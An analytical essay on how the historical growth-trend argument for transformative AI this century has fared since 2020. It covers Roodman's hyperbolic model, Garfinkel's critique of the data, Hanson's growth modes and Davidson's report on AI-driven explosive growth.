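# How the growth-trend case for transformative AI this century has fared since 2020

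## The argument from accelerating growth before 2020

The growth-trend argument starts from the observation that the world economy's growth has sped up over the past ten thousand years. If that acceleration continued, output would at some point this century begin to multiply within years instead of decades. David Roodman, Tom Davidson and Holden Karnofsky, then colleagues at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), set out this argument in 2020 and 2021, with artificial intelligence as the most plausible cause of such a change. They drew on earlier work. Three engineers had fitted a curve of accelerating growth to population figures in 1960, and economists had since offered both a mechanism for the acceleration and a competing interpretation of the same history.

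The argument concerns growth in gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) puts GWP, in 1990 dollars, at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) and $73.6 trillion in 2019. GWP therefore doubled between fifteen and sixteen times, on average once every nearly 800 years, with the latest doubling taking nineteen years, from 2000 to 2019.

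### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

An exponential economy grows at a constant rate *s*, so its doubling time is also constant. A hyperbolic economy of size *y* grows at the rate *s* × *y*^*B*, with *B* above zero, so its growth rate rises with its size and each doubling takes less time than the last. When *B* is 1, an economy that has doubled in size grows twice as fast and takes half as long to double again. The table compares two imaginary economies that start at size 1 and take 100 years to double for the first time.

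| Size | Exponential: year reached | Length of last doubling | Hyperbolic (*B* = 1): year reached | Length of last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 years | 100 | 100 years |
| 4 | 200 | 100 years | 150 | 50 years |
| 8 | 300 | 100 years | 175 | 25 years |
| 16 | 400 | 100 years | 187.5 | 12.5 years |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 100 years | 199.8 | 0.2 years |

The hyperbolic economy never gets to year 200. Each doubling takes up half of the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. If *B* is smaller but still positive, the formula takes longer to reach infinity but still does so at a definite date. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) later estimated *B* at 0.55 for GWP, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

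### Ideas, people and increasing returns

*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives the usual explanation for why a bigger economy would grow faster, a feedback loop in which more ideas lead to more output, which supports more people, who have more ideas. For most of history, a better way to grow wheat or raise sheep fed more people but did little to make each of them richer. There were then more people who might think of the next improvement.

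The loop depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without wearing it out. A field or a drill bit, by contrast, serves one user at a time. Roodman illustrates this with Thomas Jefferson's image of a man who lights his taper at another's without dimming it. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer argues that inventing something costs the same however many people use it, so a larger population gets more out of each invention and also contains more potential inventors.

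Increasing returns follow from this. If someone duplicated every worker, machine and skill in the economy, output would double without any new ideas, because the second factory could use the first one's blueprints. If the ideas also improved, output would more than double. More generally, returns are increasing when doubling all accumulable inputs, meaning those that grow when output grows, more than doubles output.

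Roodman works through an example of a toy economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (people's skills) and technology, and makes one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Reinvestment quadruples too, so in the next generation every input gains four units, going from 2 to 6. Because every input has tripled, output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36. A third round under the same rule would take each input from 6 to 42 and output to 1,764.

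If technology is instead held at 1, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. All of the acceleration comes from spending output on technology as well as everything else. Robert Solow's model, the standard growth model of the 1950s, has no such link. It assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model, and that assumption produces its steady growth. The assumption does fit the modern record of rich countries. US output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year on average since 1820, with no sustained acceleration.

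The toy economy also makes other assumptions that favor explosive growth. It leaves out land, which can't be increased through reinvestment, and it assumes that a unit of research produces as much progress in the third generation as in the first. Roodman replies to the second objection that growth can still explode when ideas get harder to find, if the resources devoted to finding them rise fast enough. That condition is quantitative, and a thought experiment can't establish whether the real economy meets it.

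### The demographic transition

The loop also needs more output to lead to more people, and in the industrial era it stopped doing that. As countries grew rich, their birth rates fell (the demographic transition). Davidson's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, dates the break to about 1880. After that, more output meant fewer children and higher incomes.

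Labour stopped being an accumulable input. Capital and technology kept accumulating, but a firm that keeps buying machines for the same number of workers gets less from each new machine, and the number of potential inventors no longer rose in step with the economy. On Davidson's account, one theory therefore explains two facts that look contradictory: growth accelerated for ten thousand years while all the inputs could grow with output, and it has since been roughly constant in the richest economies. This also means that the historical curve describes economies in which labour grew with output, which is a reason to hesitate before extending it now that labour no longer does.

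### Doomsday in 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, were the first to extend the growth trend, in *Doomsday* (1960). They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a formula to them with a typical error of about 7%. The formula divides 179 billion by the number of years left before 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years (the number of years left is raised to the power 0.99, so this is nearly plain division). The formula's population becomes infinite at that date, and they set doomsday at Friday 13 November 2026. They predicted that people would die from overcrowding rather than starvation, because technology had always kept up with population growth.

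The date was a joke; it was von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni profile. But he and his colleagues seriously proposed that animals that cannot communicate compete harder as they crowd together, while people form coalitions, so greater numbers can improve everyone's chances. The article ended with a plea for a way to reduce the average family to just over two children.

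Birth rates fell a long way without any such worldwide scheme. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in 1963 and had dropped below 1% by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). For 2026, the doomsday year, the 1960 formula gives roughly 480 billion people on 1 July and infinity later in the year. The UN projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) give about 8.3 billion people and growth of 0.83% for that year. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

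Fewer people know how long the formula looked right. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, population was still ahead of schedule. The formula gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, and Kremer's table has 5.3 billion. Population had grown faster than the curve in the 1950s and 1960s and had not yet lost that lead. But when a hyperbolic trend fails, the failure shows up in the growth rate decades before it shows up in the level. Population's growth rate had already been falling for almost thirty years. By 1990 the formula called for growth of 2.7% a year, while the actual rate over the 1980s was 1.8%.

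Others refitted the curve and got later dates. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used both population and economic output and got 2052, plus or minus ten years. The predicted date changes with the period used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* applies a hyperbolic model of output to successive periods. Applied to 500 to 1000 CE, the model predicts a blow-up around 2100, while applied to 1300 to 1950, it predicts one in the later twentieth century, which did not happen.

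### Kremer's theory of population and technology

Von Foerster and his co-authors had only a hunch about coalitions to explain their curve, but Kremer derived it from two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology *A* grows at a rate proportional to population *p*, say *g* × *p*. The second, from Malthus, is that population grows whenever income rises above subsistence, so it always reaches the limit that technology allows. With land fixed and output equal to *A* × *p*^α, where α is below 1, each 1% of technical progress allows for 1/(1 − α)% more people. Together, these assumptions imply that population grows at the rate *g* × *p*/(1 − α). This rate is proportional to population itself, which gives the hyperbola with *B* = 1.

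His figures roughly fit this. Growth was about 0.0045% a year when the world had 4 million people, 0.06% at 170 million, 0.6% at 900 million and 2% at 3 billion. In his main regression, each additional billion people is associated with about half a percentage point of extra growth. The early numbers rest on archaeology and much conjecture, and a fit across a million years cannot by itself show that people cause ideas, because some third factor might have driven both.

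Kremer answers that worry with a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology, and by 1500 the technological ranking did match the order of size. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then the hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the means of making fire, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of this ranking arising by chance at 1 in 120. This is the most persuasive evidence in the paper, though five regions are very few and they differed in much besides size. The model also fits the population data poorly. It reproduces the Old World's population density only with a feedback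 about six times as strong as the one in his main regression, and even then it predicts far too few people in the Americas.

The fuller version of the model includes a limit on how fast populations can grow. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person rises, and above some level of income people have fewer children. Population growth then falls, and for plausible values the economy settles into steady growth. So the best theory of hyperbolic growth also predicted that it would end as people became richer.

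### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that there was a single curve. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000) treats history as a series of eras, or modes, each with its own constant growth rate and a jump to the next. He fitted this model to estimates of world output by DeLong (1998), with older population figures added. For the distant past, the output estimates are population estimates multiplied by a figure for income per head, so they are not independent of the numbers that von Foerster and Kremer used. The draft of May 2000 gives the following modes.

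| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 2067 to 2120 on most of his estimates |

Hanson's curve had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which also went to infinity in 2004. But it had eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three, so we would expect a closer fit.

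The last row comes from assuming that a new mode will outpace industry by about the same factor, between 140 and 250, by which earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. Hanson suggested that computers taking over most human labour might cause this change. In the final version, Hanson (2000) wrote that the world could see such a change within the next century, with output doubling every two weeks or less. The timing is the weaker part of the projection, since two of his methods gave dates that had already passed, 1976 and 1996, and he trusted the growth rates more. But the growth rates also look doubtful for the present era, because his fitted model implies growth of about 5.5% a year and rising at the crossover around 2020, while GWP grew by less than 4% a year between 2000 and 2019.

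Karnofsky concedes on Cold Takes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. He still counts Hanson's paper in favour of taking an explosion seriously, since its projection is much the same as the smooth curve's. That is reasonable up to a point, but the two projections extrapolate from overlapping data, and Hanson's is based on only a handful of transitions.

By 2019 discussion centred on the missing part of the loop. Retelling the doomsday story, *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argued that slower population growth had called off the singularity, and that AI might bring it back by turning money directly into researchers, without the need for more births. Alexander credits most of the essay's good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. There were now two different arguments. The growth-trend argument is that the long acceleration of past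 growth gives a serious chance of explosive growth, which Davidson defines as GWP growth above 30% a year, this century. The conditional argument is that growth would explode if AI could replace human labour, and it does not depend on extrapolating the historical trend.

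## 2020: Roodman's curve and the dispute over the historical data

Most people who extended the growth trend before 2020 fitted a smooth curve to past data and read off the date at which it went to infinity. In June 2020, Roodman built a model that included chance events such as plagues and lucky inventions, which let him estimate how likely an explosion was as well as when it would come. The model put the explosion in 2047, but it did badly when he tested whether it could have predicted the last four centuries of growth from earlier data.

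### Where the numbers come from

Roodman's preferred series has 36 points between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and 24 of them fall before 1800. Each is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of income per head. The population figures before 1500 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their early numbers that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose only world estimates before 1600 are for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Roodman assumes subsistence income for 10,000 BCE and fills most of the gaps by assuming that income rose in step with population.

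That last assumption can get the direction of income changes wrong. Historians think that Europeans became richer on average after the Black Death, but in this series world income per head falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. This matters less than it might seem, because most of the early growth in world output comes from population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, population grows about 110-fold, while income per head grows by a little over half.

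Roodman takes his error margins from a database built for climate modelling. The margins are 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. He gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of the modern ones.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Without its random part, the model is plain hyperbolic growth: output *Y* grows by *sY*^(1+*B*) a year, which is a growth rate of *sY*^*B*.

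To see why such an economy reaches infinity at a definite date, it helps to follow *Y*^(−*B*), a quantity that shrinks as *Y* grows. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

−*B* × *Y*^(−*B*−1) × *sY*^(1+*B*) = −*sB*

The *Y* terms cancel, so *Y*^(−*B*) falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when *Y* is infinite. If we call that date *T*, output at any earlier time *t* is [*sB*(*T* − *t*)]^(−1/*B*). The time left until *T* is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate. With *B* at 0.55, an economy on the curve has about 91 years left when it is growing at 2% a year, and 28 years left when it is growing at 6.5%.

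Roodman published a few points from his fitted line, and two of them are enough to recover it. The line has GWP at $500 trillion in 2037, ten years before the end, and at $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, with one year to go. Cutting the remaining time by a factor of ten therefore multiplies output by 61.4, which is 10 to the power 1.79. So the curve is

GWP ≈ $30.7 quadrillion × (2047 − year)^(−1.79)

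A third published point, $1.9 quintillion about eleven months later, lies on the same curve, allowing for rounding in the date. The annual growth rate along the curve is roughly 1.79 divided by the number of years left until the curve goes to infinity, so it passes 30%, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, around 2040.

The curve fits the data well at both ends of the record but much less closely in the middle. It gives about $1.5 billion for 10,000 BCE, where the data have $1.6 billion, and $79 trillion for 2019, where they have $73.6 trillion. For 1820 it gives $1.9 trillion, two and a half times the figure in the data. An error of that size looks small on Roodman's graph because each step up the axis is a factor of ten.

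### What the random term adds

The full equation in Roodman's technical paper is

d*Y* = (*sY*^(1+*B*) + *δY*) d*t* + *σ*√(*Y* × *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*

Here *δ* is a constant rate of decay or growth from outside causes, which Roodman estimates to be very slightly negative. The d*W* stands for a small random push, up or down, at every instant, and *σ* sets the size of the pushes. Because growth depends on *Y*, the pushes have lasting effects, so a lucky century leaves a bigger economy, which then grows faster. Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BCE. One exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still had not exploded by 5000 CE.

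The random term also let Roodman fit and test the model statistically. Because the model gives a probability for each figure in the series given the one before, he could choose the parameters that make the whole record most likely and calculate their standard errors. He could also compare his model with one of constant exponential growth, which he decisively rejected.

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion to infinity look less inevitable, but it did not. Starting from GWP in 2019, the model's median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years, and its probability of no explosion is about 1 in 10^69.

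Both figures are easy to misread. The 16 years measure how precisely the data pin down the median, assuming the equation has the right form. They are not a range within which 95% of simulated explosions fall. The 1 in 10^69 is even less informative. When *B* is positive and *δ* is negative, a simulated economy cannot grow steadily for ever and must end by either exploding or decaying towards nothing. Decay outweighs growth only below about $69 million a year, a subsistence income for some 170,000 people. So 1 in 10^69 is in effect the chance that today's economy shrinks a million-fold through ordinary bad luck. The model cannot give the probability that the law of growth has changed, which is what we would like to know.

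The date depends on which data go in.

| Data | *B* | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same with annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred data, older figures scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 |
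| Preferred data, older figures scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's GWP series from 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population in place of GWP | 0.56 | 2175 |

Roodman only mildly prefers the first row. He worries that annual figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse, which would make *B* look too small, and that data from before the evolution of language describe a different kind of process. Both concerns are reasonable, but the choice between annual and decade figures alone moves the date by 26 years.

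The row that stops in 2000 deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, which uses it only as a baseline for the comparison with DeLong. Someone who fitted this model in 2000 would have expected an explosion in 31 years. With 19 more years of data, the model still put the explosion 28 years away, so the expected wait had shortened by only three years.

### Too low in the nineteenth century, too high since 1990

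Roodman himself tested how well the model could have predicted each figure from 1600 onwards using only earlier data. For 1820, he fitted the model to the series up to 1700 and ran many simulations forward from there. The actual figure fell at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the fit included part of the industrial surge. If the model were right, any three given figures would all exceed the 90th percentile once in a thousand times. But the four figures from 1990 onwards (1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019) were all lower than the model predicted.

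The pattern is visible even with hindsight. The table below compares the growth rate the formula gives for GWP at the start of each period with the average growth that followed. It uses the estimates Roodman obtained from the whole series, and all rates are continuously compounded.

| Period | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
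| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

In Roodman's formula, the growth rate depends only on the size of the economy, so the expected rate rises every decade. Actual growth peaked in the 1960s. For 2019 the formula gives about 7%, roughly double the actual rate in the years before. The 2047 date therefore assumes that growth immediately jumps to a rate the world economy has never reached, and then keeps accelerating. If we start the same formula from the growth rate of the 2010s instead, the explosion comes around 2070, which still assumes that acceleration resumes immediately.

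The model fits income per person even less well. When Roodman fitted it to world income per person, and to income per person in France as a stand-in for the most advanced economies, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BCE. The long, gradual acceleration was mostly in population. Living standards barely moved for millennia and then took off within a few generations, which a smooth curve can't easily reproduce.

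### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman follows Johansen and Sornette in reading a singularity as a sign that the model is leaving the range in which it works and that some change of regime lies ahead, not as a prediction of infinite output. Inventions take time to spread, so actual growth would stay finite, though output could still become enormous. The model also sets the share of output that goes into each kind of investment by a fixed rule, but people would surely change their behaviour in an economy that doubled every year.

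Roodman concluded that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion of some kind, most plausibly through AI. He also concluded, more generally, that the human trajectory is unstable, and that output might spike, plunge or do something more complicated. He contrasted this with the usual forecast, in which population growth fades, poorer countries finish catching up and the world settles at growth of 2.5% a year or less. He wanted to make people less confident in that forecast, but did not claim that the curve should replace it.

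The case for instability rests on theory as well as the fit. When every input to production grows out of output, the standard equations almost never produce steady growth. Roodman simulates two such economies that differ only in their starting stocks of technology, capital and skills, which are 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. One explodes and the other sinks into a poverty trap. On this view, the two centuries of steady growth in rich countries are what needs explaining, and simply extrapolating them is riskier than it looks.

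His equations also show how hard ideas can get to find before growth stops being explosive. Let *φ* be the percentage change in what a given research budget yields when technology improves by 1%. In Roodman's illustrative economy, growth is explosive as long as *φ* is above −9. He calculates about −3 for the United States between 1930 and 2015, well above that threshold. But the example assumes that population grows as output does, which stopped being true in rich countries long ago. If population no longer responds to output and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to about −1.6, and the American figure is below it. The exact threshold means little because the parameters are only illustrative, but the example shows how much the explosive tendency depends on assuming that labour is an accumulable input. Without that assumption, something else has to replace labour for growth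 to be explosive, and the conditional argument concerns that possibility.

Roodman's last variant adds natural resources, which start out plentiful and renew by 0.1% a year while production uses them up. At first the slow increase in resources brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then the booming economy depletes them much faster than they renew, and output crashes to zero. Nobody in the simulation conserves resources or switches to substitutes, and Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. It is no guide to whether or when a collapse might happen. But output takes off and then collapses without ever becoming infinite, which counters the objection that accelerating-growth models imply infinite output. The variant also makes it harder to use the historical fit as a forecast, because an economy heading for a crash can have the same long run-up as one heading for a boom.

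### Garfinkel's objection

The main challenge to the historical evidence came later in 2020, in Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Garfinkel (2020) accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend. He thinks a one-off transition from one kind of economy to another would explain the evidence at least as well.

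Roodman's statistics do not settle this, because he mostly tested his curve against constant exponential growth since 10,000 BCE, which nobody in the dispute believes in. The alternatives still in contention are a step change, Hanson's growth modes, or something messier.

Much of Garfinkel's case is about the quality of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman takes his population figures for those millennia from the same atlas that Kremer used, so the complaint also applies to seven of his 36 data points.

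In Roodman's data, the apparent acceleration in population growth before 1500 depends heavily on the estimate for 1 CE. He puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037% a year before 1 CE to 0.064% after it. If 237 million people were alive in 1 CE, the two rates would be equal. That figure is 41% higher than Roodman's, well inside the 75% margin of error he uses for that date, and Maddison tended to prefer higher estimates for Asia in 1 CE. Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak reassurance because researchers have largely copied and adjusted one another's figures. Roodman's own checks scale the older figures all up or all down together, so they do not address an error in one figure alone.

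Garfinkel also fitted a growth formula to the population data up to 1700 and got a value for *B* between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which means plain exponential growth. He also looked at archaeologists' radiocarbon dates, which some researchers use as a rough guide to a region's past population. To him, they seemed to show separate surges in different places around the start of intensive farming, but he put the chance that they are more or less useless for this question at about one in three.

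Garfinkel's other reason for doubting a single curve is that the causes of growth seem to have changed. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading better crops and animals, and slowly improving their methods. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. He cites Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which expanding trade raised wages in England, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines then made sustained research worthwhile. On that account, the size of the world's population was not the main cause. Garfinkel suspects that Kremer's model gives innovation too much credit for premodern growth, and he found that the model may not produce a hyperbola at all with more recent estimates of one key parameter.

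### The replies

Paul Christiano, who had commented on earlier drafts, conceded a good deal about the data in his reply on the forum. He agreed that the figures from 1 CE to 1500 were too noisy to carry much weight, and gave an example. Suppose output grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At the same rate, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times over the previous ten thousand years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have accelerated. But if the figure for 1 CE is too low, and output only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a much more plausible hundredfold increase. So the apparent acceleration before 1500 could come from an error in the figure for that one year.

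Christiano did not think this helped the step-change view much. A series of three exponentials has more adjustable parameters than Roodman's curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and he thought it fitted the data after 1500 terribly. He also argued that if we discard the early figures as guesswork, we should be wary of the folk history that there were exactly two revolutions. Garfinkel answered that the data after 1500 can't show which view is right. A transition spread over several centuries would also look like acceleration, and the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a boost that had little to do with any general law of growth.

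Another participant identified what looks to me like the crux, which is whether to measure history in years or in doublings of output. The period since 1500 is under 5% of Roodman's record in years, and by that measure it could easily be an anomaly. But it contains more than half of the doublings, since GWP doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and eight times between 1500 and 2019. Christiano preferred to count doublings, arguing that changes in growth tend to take about as long as the economy takes to double. Counting this way gives a lot of weight to the modern acceleration, but also to the recent slowdown, because GWP doubled three times between 1960 and 2019 without any lasting rise in its growth rate. Christiano acknowledged that decades of stagnation had made further stagnation more likely.

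Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly been testing whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer's theory predicts. Any positive value makes growth explode, and Roodman's estimate was 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this criticism as completely valid. His range of −0.2 to 0.5 for the period before 1700 then looks more like a lack of information than a refutation, because it includes both steady and explosive growth.

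Roodman also complained that people in this debate rarely say what would count as a bad fit. Any curve fits any data if we attribute the discrepancies to chance, so we have to check whether the errors look random, and in particular whether they bunch together. This is a good standard, and it weakens some of the earlier evidence for hyperbolic growth. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, account for more than 99% of the variation in world output and population between 1 and 1973 CE. But many smooth upward curves would score highly on a series that rises so steeply, and the period ends just as growth began to slow. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) reports that world output followed a hyperbola from 1000 CE until about 1955, with no take-off at the Industrial Revolution, and then moved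 to a slower path. Roodman's test gives a different result for the nineteenth century, though in both analyses recent growth falls short of the curve. His own model doesn't fully meet the standard either, because he reports that its errors are correlated from one figure to the next, which they should not be if the model is right. When he posted the technical paper to a public archive in May 2026, it still had the text and data of June 2020, with the median explosion in 2047.

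By the end of the exchange, the participants agreed more about future growth than about past growth. Roodman said that growth might well come in episodes, and that these might all be over, but he noted that Hanson's episodes also point to very fast growth ahead. Garfinkel agreed that two past jumps in the growth rate would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more. That estimate has no time limit, though, and the growth-trend argument is about this century. Without a reliable curve, we can infer little from history about when the next jump would come.

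Roodman argued that even slight confidence in his model should change how we think about extreme outcomes, because output in some of its simulated futures grows so large that expected future output is infinite. I find this less persuasive than the rest of his reply. The infinity comes from the formula, which he had already said we should not take literally, and is no guide to how much confidence the formula deserves. Christiano claimed less. He did not trust the dates or probabilities that come out of Roodman's model, and said that Roodman didn't either. His conclusion from history was "maybe, maybe not", which he considered a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. He said that to get any further, he looked at what was happening in technology.

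## 2021: Davidson and Karnofsky tie the case to AI

Davidson's report began as a check on a colleague's forecast. In a 2020 draft, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. By transformative AI she meant AI that makes GWP grow by 20–30% a year. If economists had strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, her forecast would have to be wrong. In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Davidson asked whether economics rules out explosive growth this century. He concluded that it does not, which is a much weaker claim than that explosive growth is likely. His argument did not rely on Roodman's curve.

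### Why Davidson did not extend the curve

Davidson thought that Roodman's model stopped applying around 1880, when the demographic transition broke the link from output to population. He took the model's overestimates of growth since then as a sign that the economy no longer fit the conditions it describes, and these errors did not change his view of earlier growth. He argued that we should not trust such models unless AI can replace human workers. AI workers would then multiply as output grew, much as people once did.

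This defence has a drawback, because if the model applies only before 1880, the evidence for it consists largely of the figures that Garfinkel doubted.

Davidson also worked out what the historical data would imply for someone with no view about the causes of growth. Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2043, partly because it overestimates current growth. Davidson built a variant that starts from the actual growth rate. Each time GWP rises by 60%, the variant multiplies the growth rate by a factor drawn at random from the historical record, with recent changes more likely to be drawn. This moves the median date to 2093, with a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never comes. The early data matter a lot. When Davidson fitted Roodman's own model to shorter periods, it gave better than even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if the data began in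 1300, but not if they began in 1600.

Davidson expected growth to slow without advanced AI. Economists have found it hard to explain why growth should be steady. In most theories of technical progress, growth is steady only if some parameter has exactly the right value. If it is slightly higher, output heads for infinity, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades away. He thought the best explanation was a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find but an exponentially growing number of researchers makes up for it. He gave about a 75% probability that this explains the steady growth of the past century. As population growth slows this century, the number of researchers would probably grow more slowly too, and so would living standards.

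Economists who make long-run forecasts did not expect explosive growth either. In a 2018 survey that Davidson used, they forecast on average that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year until 2100, and none gave more than a 10% chance that growth would average above 6%. Davidson considered this the strongest evidence against explosive growth, but he had reasons to discount it. The respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, and the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention the possibility of advanced AI.

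### Three arguments for taking an explosion seriously

One of Davidson's arguments does not depend on a theory of growth. GWP growth rose from 0.03% a year to 0.3% over thousands of years, then to 3% over a few hundred. He argued that if we don't know why this happened, 120 years of steady growth in the richest countries is not enough to rule out another rise. This is the most modest form of the growth-trend argument. It gives no date, and it works equally well if growth rose in a few sudden steps.

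Another argument uses history as evidence that a feedback loop can speed up growth. Suppose a company announced robots that could do any job more cheaply than a person. More output would pay for more robots, which would produce more goods and ideas and so raise output again. If a similar loop between ideas and people sped up growth before 1880, we should expect the loop between ideas and robots to do so now. Garfinkel's objections matter here because the analogy is weaker if new ideas were not the main cause of growth before the Industrial Revolution. Davidson admitted that most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a one-off change around that time, but he still thought it likely that the ideas loop had played an important role.

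The remaining argument, the conditional one, takes models that economists built to explain steady growth since 1900 and adds the assumption that machines can replace workers. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a shorter version for general readers, explains the idea with laptops. A billion new laptops would make many people more productive. After ten billion, another billion would make little difference, because there would be nobody left to use them. But if we could also build AI systems that use laptops as well as people do, we would not run out of users.

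The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When the elasticity between capital and labour is below 1, a fixed number of workers can produce only so much, no matter how many machines they have. When it is above 1, adding machines can raise output without limit.

In the report's appendices, Davidson worked out how much automation some of these models require. In one of them, growth accelerates if

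*a* / (1 − *a*) > 1 − *φ*

where *a* is capital's share of income, which for simplicity is the same in ordinary production and in research. As before, a lower *φ* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Davidson used a value of −2, close to the −2.1 that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had estimated from American data, so the right-hand side is 3. Capital's share is about 40%, which makes the left-hand side 0.67, far too low. It reaches 3 when capital's share is 75%. If machines took over all the work and only land and natural resources kept a separate share of 10%, the left-hand side would be 9.

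So an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom's team measured, provided machines do most of the work. Davidson thought capital's share could reach 75% by the end of the century, but it would have to rise much faster than it has been. By his figures it had risen by about 5% in twenty years, and even if that means five percentage points, going from 40% to 75% at that pace would take 140 years. He put little weight on this threshold, because it disappears in more general models.

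If machines do all the research but people still make the goods, growth in these models accelerates only if *φ* is above zero, and Bloom's estimate is well below that. Davidson's main reply was that automated researchers would probably work out how to automate production too. That may be right, but it assumes that research can automate the remaining tasks, which sceptics doubt.

### How fast would a fully automated economy grow?

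Suppose machines can do every job. Output then depends only on the stock of capital, which includes the robots and computers as well as the buildings that house them:

*Y* = *A* × *K*

Here *K* is the stock of capital and *A* is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. If people reinvest a share *s* of output, and a share *d* of the capital wears out each year, capital grows by *sAK* − *dK* a year. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate:

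growth = *sA* − *d*

Output grows at the same rate as long as *A* is constant. Because the machines run themselves, reinvestment alone can keep growth going.

But growth would not have to be fast. If people reinvest a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, the growth rate depends on *A* as follows.

| Yearly output per unit of capital (*A*) | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5% |
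| 0.6 | 10% |
| 1.0 | 20% |
| 1.4 | 30% |

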